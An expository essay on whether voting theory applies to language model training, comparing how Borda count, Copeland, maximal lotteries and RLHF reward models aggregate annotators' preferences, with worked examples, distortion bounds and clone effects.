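# Can voting models be applied to AI outputs that are generated and depend on context?

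## What does a voting model assume, and how do AI outputs differ?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Its best-known part, the theory of voting, took shape in eighteenth-century France, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over how to pick the winner of an election. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply social choice theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The companies that build these models train them on the judgements of many people who disagree, so they need some procedure for combining those judgements into the behaviour of one model. But results about elections may not hold for language models. An election starts from a list of candidates that every voter can read, whereas a language model composes a new text each time, from a vast number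 of possible texts, and whether that text is good depends on what the user asked and on many other things.

### The parts of a vote

A voting model has four parts: voters, alternatives, ballots and a rule. The alternatives are the options voters choose among, and in the standard theory the sets of voters and alternatives are both finite. Each voter submits a ballot, which may name one alternative, approve several, grade them all or rank them from best to worst. The rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of ballots. The outcome may be a winner, a tie or a complete ranking.

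The choice of rule matters more than most people expect. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count gives an alternative one point for every rival that a voter places below it, which here means two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. C scores 25, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice. C has six first places, A has eight and B has nine, so C is eliminated. Four of its ballots go to A and two to B, and A wins 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head results. C beats A 15 to 8, B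 beats C 13 to 10, and A beats B 12 to 11. The rule accepts these results from largest margin to smallest, dropping any that contradicts those already accepted. It keeps C over A and B over C, drops A over B, and elects B.

Nobody has miscounted. The ballots simply do not contain a winner until someone decides which features of them should count.

One popular answer is that an alternative should win if it beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The 23 voters have none, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a majority cycle can arise even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, a sensible rule may not choose it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates: three rank them ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six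 CBDA. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, yet Borda count gives B 44 points and C only 38. Whether the Condorcet winner should always win is still disputed. Borda's defenders can reply that B loses to C by a single vote and beats D by 21 to 0, and that such margins should matter.

Theorists therefore often start instead with the properties that any acceptable rule should have. The least demanding is Pareto efficiency, which requires the outcome to rank one alternative above another if every voter does. So any acceptable ranking for the 21 voters must put B above D.

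Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter condition. It requires the group's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Borda count fails it, as the example of the 23 voters shows. Suppose two of the nine BCA voters change their minds about A and now rank the alternatives BAC. No one has changed their ranking of B and C, but C falls from 25 points to 23 while B stays at 24, so B now wins instead of C.

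### Arrow's theorem and its fixed list

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet several such demands at once when there are three or more alternatives. The rule would have to accept any rankings the voters submit and always return a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle. It would also have to satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it could not be a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a rule without dictators or vetoes has to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, which still leaves a great many rules to choose from.

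In Arrow's problem, the alternatives and the people are fixed in advance, and only the people's preferences can vary (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). If three people rank three alternatives and ties are allowed, each person has 13 possible rankings, which makes 2,197 possible combinations. The voting rule must handle all of them, but they are always rankings of the same three alternatives.

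An office that holds an election every few years, with a new slate each time, falls outside Arrow's framework. The encyclopedia's entry argues that the theorem is still relevant, because if no good method exists for one slate, then presumably none exists for a series of slates. A language model that receives a new prompt from each user is in much the same position. But this inference extends only the impossibility result. A rule that works well for one slate may still produce a series of decisions that make no sense together, and Arrow's framework can't describe that problem.

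*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to language models. It treats sequences of prompts and answers as the alternatives and assumes that every human rater ranks all of them. Given that assumption, Arrow's conclusion follows, and Mishra infers that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through a democratic process. The assumption is the weak point, because raters never submit rankings of that kind.

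### Training on human comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) describes it in notation that works for most of the literature. Trainers start with a collection of prompts and a model that already writes fluent text. For a prompt x, which may include a whole earlier conversation, the model produces two responses, y and y′, and a human annotator picks the better one. The data consist of many thousands of these choices.

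Next the trainers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives a numerical score to any pair of a prompt and a response. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the score gap determines how often people will prefer one response to the other:

Pr(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal scores, choices are expected to split evenly between them. With a gap of one point, 73 per cent of choices are expected to favour the higher-scoring response, and with a gap of three points, 95 per cent. The trainers choose the scoring function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The result is a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y in each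 context x.

In this procedure, the annotators are the voters and their choices are the ballots. Fitting the scores acts as the voting rule, though few trainers would call it one. If 60 annotators prefer y and 40 prefer y′, the fitted scores combine those preferences into a collective decision. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats the annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

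In a variant called Constitutional AI, a second language model, rather than a person, compares the responses. People contribute by writing the list of principles that the model uses to compare them.

### Four mismatches

The fullest comparison of the two settings is Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024). They find differences in the space of alternatives, the ballots, the goal and how people judge success.

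An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see a few samples from a space that Dai and Fleisig describe as infinite but structured. Nobody can survey all the possible texts, and the few that annotators see are there because a model happened to produce them. This remains true if a cap on length makes the number of texts finite, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred pieces each. A large number of options does not by itself rule out voting. Conitzer and colleagues mention votes on a long list of propositions, each of which the group must accept or reject. The number of possible packages doubles with every proposition, yet a voter understands what the packages are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that takes up Dai and Fleisig's comparison, adds that training changes the model, so later annotators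 compare responses from a different source.

The set of possible texts is structured as well as infinite, because texts resemble one another in content, tone and length. In a mayoral election, by contrast, a voter's view of one candidate reveals little about their view of another. Dai and Fleisig represent each alternative as a point a in a space of d numerical features, and each voter i as a list of weights θᵢ on those features. The voter's reward for a text is the weighted sum ⟨θᵢ, a⟩. Under this assumption, a few comparisons provide information about how voters would value texts that no one has read. These inferences depend on whether the features capture what people care about.

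Voting theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all the alternatives. An annotator compares only a few pairs of responses, and most responses reach only a few annotators. Nothing guarantees which annotators judge which responses, and the annotators may not resemble the people who will use the system. Several of the concepts above need more data than this. For example, confirming that a response is a Condorcet winner requires knowing how it compares with every other response, but annotators have compared it with only a handful.

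The goal also differs: an election only has to pick a winner, whereas RLHF needs a function that can score any alternative, including responses that did not exist when the annotators did their work. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that had to produce a measure of how good any future candidate would be. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways the reward model has to generalize: from the responses people judged to other responses, from the trainers' prompts to other prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else.

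Some classical properties have no clear meaning under such a goal. Dai and Fleisig's example is the requirement that an alternative win if a majority of voters rank it first. They rewrite other properties, such as unanimity. In their version, if every voter in the population values a above a′ by more than some margin ε, the score of a must exceed that of a′ by more than ε.

Their version of Condorcet consistency replaces the majority with an average. It requires a to score higher than a′ whenever the mean of ⟨θᵢ, a − a′⟩ over the voters exceeds ε. If two voters value a above a′ by one unit and a third values a′ above a by three, a majority prefers a but the average favours a′. With ε at zero, a rule that is Condorcet-consistent in the new sense must then side with the minority. That may be the right decision, since the third voter cares more, but it abandons Condorcet's majority criterion,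 so a theorem about Condorcet winners does not automatically apply to the new definition.

The literature is divided on whether strategic voting matters. Dai and Fleisig think it is less pressing when there are so many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function. Conitzer and colleagues are more concerned, and give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, while a rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the rater wants. The median would be 6 either way. Manipulation is easiest in a case like this, with a single response and a known set of raters, but the example shows that a large space of alternatives does not by itself protect the responses people do rate.

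Voting theorists judge a rule by its properties, or by its distortion, which measures how far the winner's total value to the voters could fall below that of the best alternative in the worst case consistent with the ballots. Machine-learning researchers mostly ask how accurately the reward model predicts new comparisons and how well the resulting policy performs. Dai and Fleisig argue that preference modelling involves two problems, generalising from the data to new outputs and aggregating the views of people who disagree, and that research on RLHF has worked almost entirely on the first. Their criticism is fair, because accurate prediction doesn't settle how to aggregate. When 60 per cent of people prefer y, the best possible forecast of a single choice is right 60 per cent of the time, but reaching that accuracy doesn't justify letting the 60 per cent prevail over the other 40. Voting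 theorists have studied aggregation for centuries but have hardly considered alternatives that appear after voting has ended.

### What is the alternative?

We need to know what the voters are voting on before we can tell which theorems carry over to AI outputs. Papers define what is being voted on in several ways that are not equivalent.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) fixes a prompt and treats all responses up to some maximum length as the alternatives. (A maximal lottery is a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of one winner.) The paper omits the prompt from its notation because the prompt doesn't vary within an election. This approach is the closest fit to classical voting theory, and it treats a language model as an enormous number of unconnected elections, one for each prompt.

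Dai and Fleisig instead define an alternative as a prompt together with a response, because they want one reward function that can score every such pair. They openly assume that all alternatives are commensurable. It must make sense, for example, to ask whether an answer to a tax question is better than a poem about autumn, though annotators are never asked to make such comparisons.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, predicted choices depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted choices within that prompt unchanged, so comparisons within prompts cannot determine the ranking between prompts. If the reward model produces such a ranking anyway, the ranking comes from the model's design. The policy hardly needs it, since it only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given. The wider definition does provide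 a common set of features, through which a vote on one prompt can inform the scores on another.

Conitzer and colleagues consider several kinds of alternatives that people could vote on. One is parameter settings, the billions of numbers inside the network, but they dismiss this as conceptually intractable. People could instead vote on a handful of sampled responses, as in most RLHF, or every possible response could be an alternative, with people writing the one they prefer. The alternatives could also be probability distributions over responses. On a controversial question, they argue, always giving the same answer may be unfair, because any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to somebody. They also observe that people can vote on one kind of thing while the rule selects another, as when voters rank responses and the rule returns a distribution.

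Papers also differ on who or what the voters are. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, and every point in the feature space as an alternative. They think unanimity is a more realistic demand in this setting, since a few principles will agree on a comparison more often than a large group of raters. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat users' queries as the voters. The candidates are the capabilities, or circuits, that a model acquired before this stage of training, and each query "prefers" the circuit that would answer it best. This setup involves no human disagreement. Both uses are legitimate, because the mathematics of voting applies to any set of rankings. But a fairness property that seems compelling for citizens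 may be much less compelling for queries, so it needs a separate justification there.

The answers diverge because of context. A list of candidates means the same thing to everyone in the polling station, but the response "Yes, go ahead" cannot be judged without knowing the question, and often who asked it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences cannot be the target for AI systems of broad scope, because preferences are dynamic and contextual. That conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. A vote can respect variation across contexts by specifying the context, or by having people choose between whole rules for responding to contexts. Whether people can cast meaningful ballots of either kind is a separate question.

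This leaves three things people can vote on. They can vote on responses in a given context, as annotators already do. They can vote on a policy, which covers the model's behaviour in all contexts at once. Voting on a policy keeps the sensible part of voting on parameter settings, since voters care about the settings only for the behaviour they produce. Or they can vote on principles, which are general statements in words about how the model should behave, and let someone or something else apply them.

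Each way of applying a voting model to AI outputs has to pass two tests. First, it must be clear who the voters are, what they are choosing among and what their ballots mean before anyone counts them. Second, it must be clear what the vote loses, because an object simple enough to put on a ballot may leave out the dependence on context that made the model's output right or wrong.

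## What happens when people vote on the responses to one prompt?

Voting models are easiest to apply to one prompt with a fixed candidate pool, the finite set of responses that people compare. Suppose the pool holds three answers, A, B and C, and so many people have compared each pair that the trainers know exactly what share of the population prefers one answer to the other. This is an ordinary election, and we can work out which voting rule each training method applies.

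### Reward models count Borda points

Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. Let D be the generator distribution, the probabilities with which a model produces the responses that go into comparisons. The Borda score of y is the share of the vote that y wins, on average, against a response from D:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z), summing over every z in the pool.

A response ties with itself, so P(y ≻ y) counts as one half. If D gives every response the same probability, these scores rank the responses in the same order as the classical points do.

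Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, as long as the model is free to give each response any score. The trainers choose the scores r that minimize

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summing over all pairs y, z.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. That derivative equals D(y) times the sum over z of D(z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]. Setting it to zero gives

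Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y) for every response y.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

The proof also shows that the reward model matches each response's average win rate but need not match the result of any single contest. For the 23 voters from the previous section, whose majorities form a cycle, the fitted scores put C about 0.06 above B and 0.29 above A if D is uniform. The model then predicts that 51 per cent of people prefer C to B, when 43 per cent do. No set of scores could get all three contests right, because a single scale cannot represent a cycle.

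The result depends on D as well as on the voters. Suppose the voters' preferences stay the same, but the model writes B half the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each. C is now compared with B more often, and B beats it. B's Borda score becomes 0.511 and C's becomes 0.505, so B wins.

The second stage of training uses the scores, r(y), to change how likely the model is to give each response. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(b·r(y)), where b grows as the trainers weaken the penalty for departing from the original model. Responses with higher Borda scores get larger multipliers. Without any penalty, the Borda winner gets all the probability, but under a strong penalty, a winner that the original model rarely wrote will stay rare.

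Few of the 23 voters put C first, but only four put it last, whereas eleven put A last. Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses like C, though its critics have long complained that such responses tend to be bland. Chatbot responses seem to fit both descriptions.

### Majority labels give a different rule

Many trainers collect several judgements on a pair of responses but record only the majority's choice, not the size of the majority, because they regard the dissenting judgements as noise. They then train the reward model on a label of 1 wherever P(y ≻ z) is above one half and 0 wherever it is below.

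The proof still applies, with these ones and zeros in place of the true shares. A response's score now depends on how much of the pool it beats by majority vote. If D is uniform, this is the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A Condorcet winner therefore always comes first. For the 21 voters in the earlier example, majority labels put C first, where Borda count chose B. (Labels without a cycle push the fitted gaps towards infinity. Trainers can keep them finite with a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order alone if every pair is equally common.)

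So a step that looks like data cleaning changes the voting rule, which also explains some contradictory statements in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens ordinary reward modelling to computing a Copeland winner, which is accurate for majority labels but not for individual ones. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This result offers limited reassurance because the fitting procedure treats a single label as a unanimous vote, even though it records only one person's opinion. If 13 of 23 people prefer B to C, a randomly chosen evaluator will pick C 43 per cent of the time.

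The Copeland rule often fails to pick a single winner. Among the 23 voters, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie. The *Minimaximalist* paper gives such ties as a reason to randomize.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. Let M(y, z) be the margin by which voters prefer y to z, which is negative if they prefer z. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, the average of M(y, z) is at least zero when y is drawn from p and z from q. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

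Such a lottery always exists. Suppose two players each name a response, and the player whose response more voters prefer collects the margin of votes from the other. This game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that never loses on average. That strategy is a maximal lottery, and a linear program can find it.

For the 23 voters, the margins are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers. The lottery must not lose to any single answer:

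- Against A, its average margin is 7c − b.
- Against B, it is a − 3c.
- Against C, it is 3b − 7a.

All three are zero when a = 3c and b = 7c. The probabilities add up to one, so the maximal lottery gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11.

Surprisingly, the lottery selects C, the Borda winner, only one time in eleven, and selects A, which has the lowest Borda score, three times as often. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. B therefore benefits from the large gap between C and A, while C gets little because A and B are so close. C's large win over A raises its Borda score, but in the lottery that win mainly lowers A's probability. This leaves B, which beats C, as the most likely answer.

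If a Condorcet winner exists, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, however narrow its victories. With two responses and a vote of 51 to 49, the response with 51 votes always wins. Among the 21 voters, C is certain to win, but if a single voter who ranks C first and B second swapped the two, B would be certain to win. Halpern and colleagues are right that the lottery records unresolved disagreement when majorities form a cycle, but most disagreement doesn't produce a cycle, and an ordinary minority's preferred response has no chance of being chosen.

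### Nash learning and the colour experiments

Nobody can write out the table of margins for every text a model might produce. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) plays the same game with policies instead. Two policies each produce a response to the prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Training looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, usually by having the model compete against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that at a fixed prompt the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. Practical versions add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which pulls the answer some way back towards what the model wrote before. (The full method also averages the payoff over many prompts.)

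Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on one prompt, which asked for a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. They simulated a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons, each time picking two colours and one voter at random. They started from copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy as a reward model, a second against that reward model in the standard way, and a third with Self-Play Preference Optimization, an algorithm from the NLHF family.

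In the first experiment, three fifths of the voters ranked blue first, red second and green last. The rest ranked red first, green second and blue last. Standard training produced a model that almost always answered red, while self-play produced one that almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, standard training led to blue instead, so the earlier choice of red had depended on a colour that nobody ranked first. The self-play model answered blue both times. In the last experiment, the voters' majority preferences formed a perfect cycle. The self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard model settled on green by chance in training.

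These results confirm that the algorithms implement the rules predicted by the theory, even in a neural network with a finite sample of comparisons. They don't show that people would be happier with the second model. The paper treats red as a failure because a majority ranked blue first. But every voter ranked red first or second, and two fifths ranked blue last, so a supporter of Borda count would call red the better answer.

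The stability in the second experiment also depends on blue being a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim independence of irrelevant alternatives for maximal lotteries only "in a probabilistic sense", and the example with 23 voters shows how weak this form of independence is. When all three answers are available, B is more than twice as likely to be chosen as A. Removing C, the least likely answer, makes A certain to win, by 12 votes to 11.

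### What does a random answer mean?

Few people want to choose a president by lottery, because everyone has to live with the result of a single draw. A language model makes a new draw for each user, so one unlucky draw doesn't decide what everyone reads. Each answer's probability becomes roughly its share of the audience. If 11,000 people ask the question that divided our 23 voters, about 3,000 will read answer A, 7,000 will read B and 1,000 will read C.

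But users who ask the same question get different answers for reasons unrelated to them. This hardly matters if the question is about a favourite colour, but if it is about whether to report a colleague, two people in identical positions can get opposite advice, and so can one person who asks twice.

The lottery's odds are also the same for every user. If the users have the same preferences as the 23 voters, the lottery gives 37 per cent of them their first choice and 37 per cent their last. Always answering B would give 39 per cent their first choice. Always answering C would give only 26 per cent their first choice, but only 17 per cent their last. The lottery is a compromise for a system that must treat all users alike. A chatbot often doesn't have to, and if it had each user's preferences, it could give everyone their first choice.

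### How much welfare can a vote lose?

The comparison between rules has so far been about which majorities should count. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead ask how well off a rule leaves people on average. They assume that each user i assigns every response y a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability σ(η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z))). This applies the Bradley-Terry model to each user separately, so users can value the same response differently.

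The parameter η measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. When η is 5, people pick the response they value more 99 per cent of the time if the two utilities differ by 1, but only 62 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1. A rule's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the rule guarantees half of the highest possible average utility.

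Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5, and 4.8 per cent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.02. The few feel strongly and choose consistently, while the many barely care and choose almost at random. The two effects cancel, and every comparison splits evenly. Response a has an average utility of about 0.048 and the others about 0.019, but in the data all the responses look the same. If each user supplies only one comparison, a voting rule can do no better than guess, and in a large pool it will almost certainly miss a. Gölz and colleagues show that in this way every rule must suffer a distortion of at least

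(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If users supply several comparisons each, the bound still covers any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others.

Maximal lotteries reach this bound exactly, and the proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(Lu − ℓv), where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

A maximal lottery wins at least half the vote, on average, against the response with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users therefore gives 0 ≤ L·U − ℓ·U*, where U is the lottery's average utility and U* is the highest possible. So U*/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals the expression above.

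This argument doesn't work for Borda, because a Borda winner need not beat the best response head to head. Gölz and colleagues applied the inequality twice, which squares the factor, and concluded that Borda's distortion is between order η and order η². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since largely closed the gap by proving that the Borda count and the Copeland rule both have a distortion of at most twice the unavoidable factor, or about η. Their result covers the ordinary Borda count, in which every pair of responses carries equal weight.

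| η | Maximal lotteries (best possible) | Borda: upper bound from Gölz and colleagues | Borda and Copeland: upper bound from Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, does far worse. When η is 5 and the pool has 150 or more responses, its distortion is at least about 73, because many similar good responses can split the vote and let a poor one win. This is a decent reason to ask people to compare responses rather than name a favourite.

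The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistency carries information about the strength of their preferences. People who hardly care choose almost at random, so their votes cancel out and those who care a lot have more influence on the totals. If everyone always picked the response they liked even slightly better, comparisons wouldn't show how strongly anyone preferred it. Asking each person for more comparisons would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under certain structural conditions, to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

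The usual defence of maximal lotteries is that majorities should prevail. These theorems support them for a different reason, which is that they protect average utility, and this sometimes requires a majority to lose. In the example with 4.8 per cent of users, the response with the highest average utility is one that the other 95.2 per cent like least. Anyone who denies that this response is best, or who doubts that one person's 0.02 can be compared with another's 1, has no reason to choose a rule by its distortion.

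When a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, maximal lotteries keep their guarantee relative to the best policy that stays equally close. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard RLHF, however, can grow exponentially in η. In their example, nearly all comparisons pit response a or response b against a popular response c. This makes b look better than a, although a has far higher average utility. The original model almost never writes c, so the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it too, and the trained model writes b rather than a. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model writes. When the two match, a version of RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion of order η. The case against standard RLHF is therefore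 weaker than it looked in 2025, at least for trainers who collect comparisons on their own model's output.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly, using ratings that 3,369 people had given to four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and trained on the results. A single lottery for everyone, learned by NLHF, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group fared worst. Serving the four coffees in equal proportions, with no learning, did better at 1.12. The learned lottery raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. A method that gave different lotteries to different groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, reduced the figure to 1.08.

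They repeated the exercise with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated while playing sixteen personas. The single lottery scored 1.36 and the group-based method 1.07. No people took part in that study, so the coffee ratings are better evidence. Still, both suggest that even the best single lottery can serve some groups noticeably worse than necessary, because it must be the same for everyone.

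### What has to be fixed first

A vote on the responses to one prompt makes sense once someone supplies the candidate responses, because it is then clear who the voters are, what they are choosing among and what each comparison means. People can still argue about whether Borda count, the Copeland rule or a maximal lottery is best, as voting theorists do for ordinary elections.

Every result above takes the pool of responses as given. In practice a model writes them, and several of the rules are sensitive to near-copies of the same answer. The Borda proof also assumes the reward model can score each response independently, but a real reward model scores all responses to all prompts with one set of parameters. Gölz and colleagues explicitly study one prompt at a time and leave aside how to estimate preferences at one prompt from votes at similar ones.

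The theorems also assume that the prompt contains everything relevant about the situation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, noting that an answer that suits a comedy show may be quite wrong at work. If one annotator pictured a comedy show and another pictured an office, they were voting on different questions, so a majority among such votes means very little.

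## What changes when the options are generated?

In an election, each candidate appears on the ballot once. A language model tends to repeat the same few answers in different words, so trainers who sample ten responses to a prompt may get seven versions of one answer, two of another and one of a third. These proportions depend on how often the model generates each answer rather than on anyone's preferences, but they can still determine which answer wins.

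### One extra copy

Suppose 60 voters prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B to A. Any sensible rule picks A. Then the model writes B′, a slightly clumsier version of B. Now 60 voters rank the answers A, B, B′ and 40 rank them B, B′, A. A gets two Borda points from each of the 60 and none from the 40, for a total of 120. B gets one from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

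Voting theorists call B′ a clone of B, and they call a rule independent of clones if adding one never changes the outcome. Borda count fails this test, so a standard reward model, which ranks responses by their Borda scores, fails it too. The Copeland rule and maximal lotteries, which use majority comparisons, still choose A because it beats both B and B′ by 60 to 40. Maximal lotteries are safe against exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original.

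Including several versions of an answer can also make it lose. If 60 voters prefer answer A, 40 prefer answer B, and each votes only for their favourite, A wins when the pool contains one version of each. If the pool contains two versions of A, its supporters may split evenly between them, giving each version 30 votes, and B wins with 40.

### Picking the best of several

This kind of vote-splitting matters because some trainers show annotators more than two responses at a time and ask for the best. The usual formula gives response y a chance of e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^(r(z)) over all the responses shown. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With more, it implies that the ratio between any two responses' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on which other responses are shown. Choice theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition has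 the same name but concerns the group's ranking rather than how often people choose each option.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that people's choices among texts violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Their example is a model that guesses someone's favourite pet, in a population where half the people like dogs and half like cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. Adding "feline" gives dog lovers no reason to change their choice, so "dog" should keep half the votes while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. But if all three have equal scores, the formula predicts a third each.

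A reward model that relies on the formula can score the less popular answer higher. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, and each annotator chooses from two wordings of the first and one of the second. If those who prefer the first answer split evenly between its wordings, each wording gets 30 per cent of the choices and the other answer gets 40. The reward model can match these shares exactly by scoring the less popular answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each wording of the popular one. The next stage of training then makes the language model more likely to give the less popular answer.

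Xu and colleagues also derive how much support an answer needs to avoid this. Let ζ be the share of the model's responses that express the answer. When annotators pick the best of three responses, the condition simplifies to support from more than (1 + ζ)/3 of the population, so the threshold rises as the model gives the answer more often. An answer that makes up 80 per cent of the responses needs more than 60 per cent support, or more than 66 per cent when annotators pick the best of four. In pairwise comparisons the threshold is always one half.

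To test this on real text, they used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, preferring a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs almost always gave GPT-4's answers the higher score. When each question instead came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, but the trained reward model favoured GPT-3.5. The 70 per cent was split among three similar answers, so each was chosen less often than the GPT-3.5 answer, which got 30 per cent.

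The experiment involved no people, so it confirms how the formula handles such choices but not how often people make them. The pet example hardly needs an experiment, though, because a second word for "cat" gives people who prefer dogs no reason to change their choice.

The number of ways to word an idea can distort some training methods even when they learn from pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which tries to make each answer as common as it is popular, treats the logarithm of a text's probability as its reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings and 40 per cent prefer one with 100. Fitting the comparisons makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The model then expresses the popular idea only 13 per cent of the time (15/115). Longer messages usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues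 expect such methods to favour longer messages.

### Weighting responses by the space they represent

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a repair for reward models. They represent each response as a point in a space of numerical features, such as an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The weight of a response, w(y), is the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool. Trainers fit the scores as before, except that they multiply the term for each pair, y and z, by w(y)w(z). The fitted scores then rank responses by

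Σ w(z) P(y ≻ z), summing over every z in the pool.

This is the Borda score with the weights in place of the generator distribution.

In their example, the space is a square with sides of length one, and the pool has responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response drops to 0.025 and its copy gets 0.395, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone.

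The weights would also fix the election with 23 voters, in which B overtook C once the model wrote B more often. If the two copies of B together take up a third of the space, C wins again.

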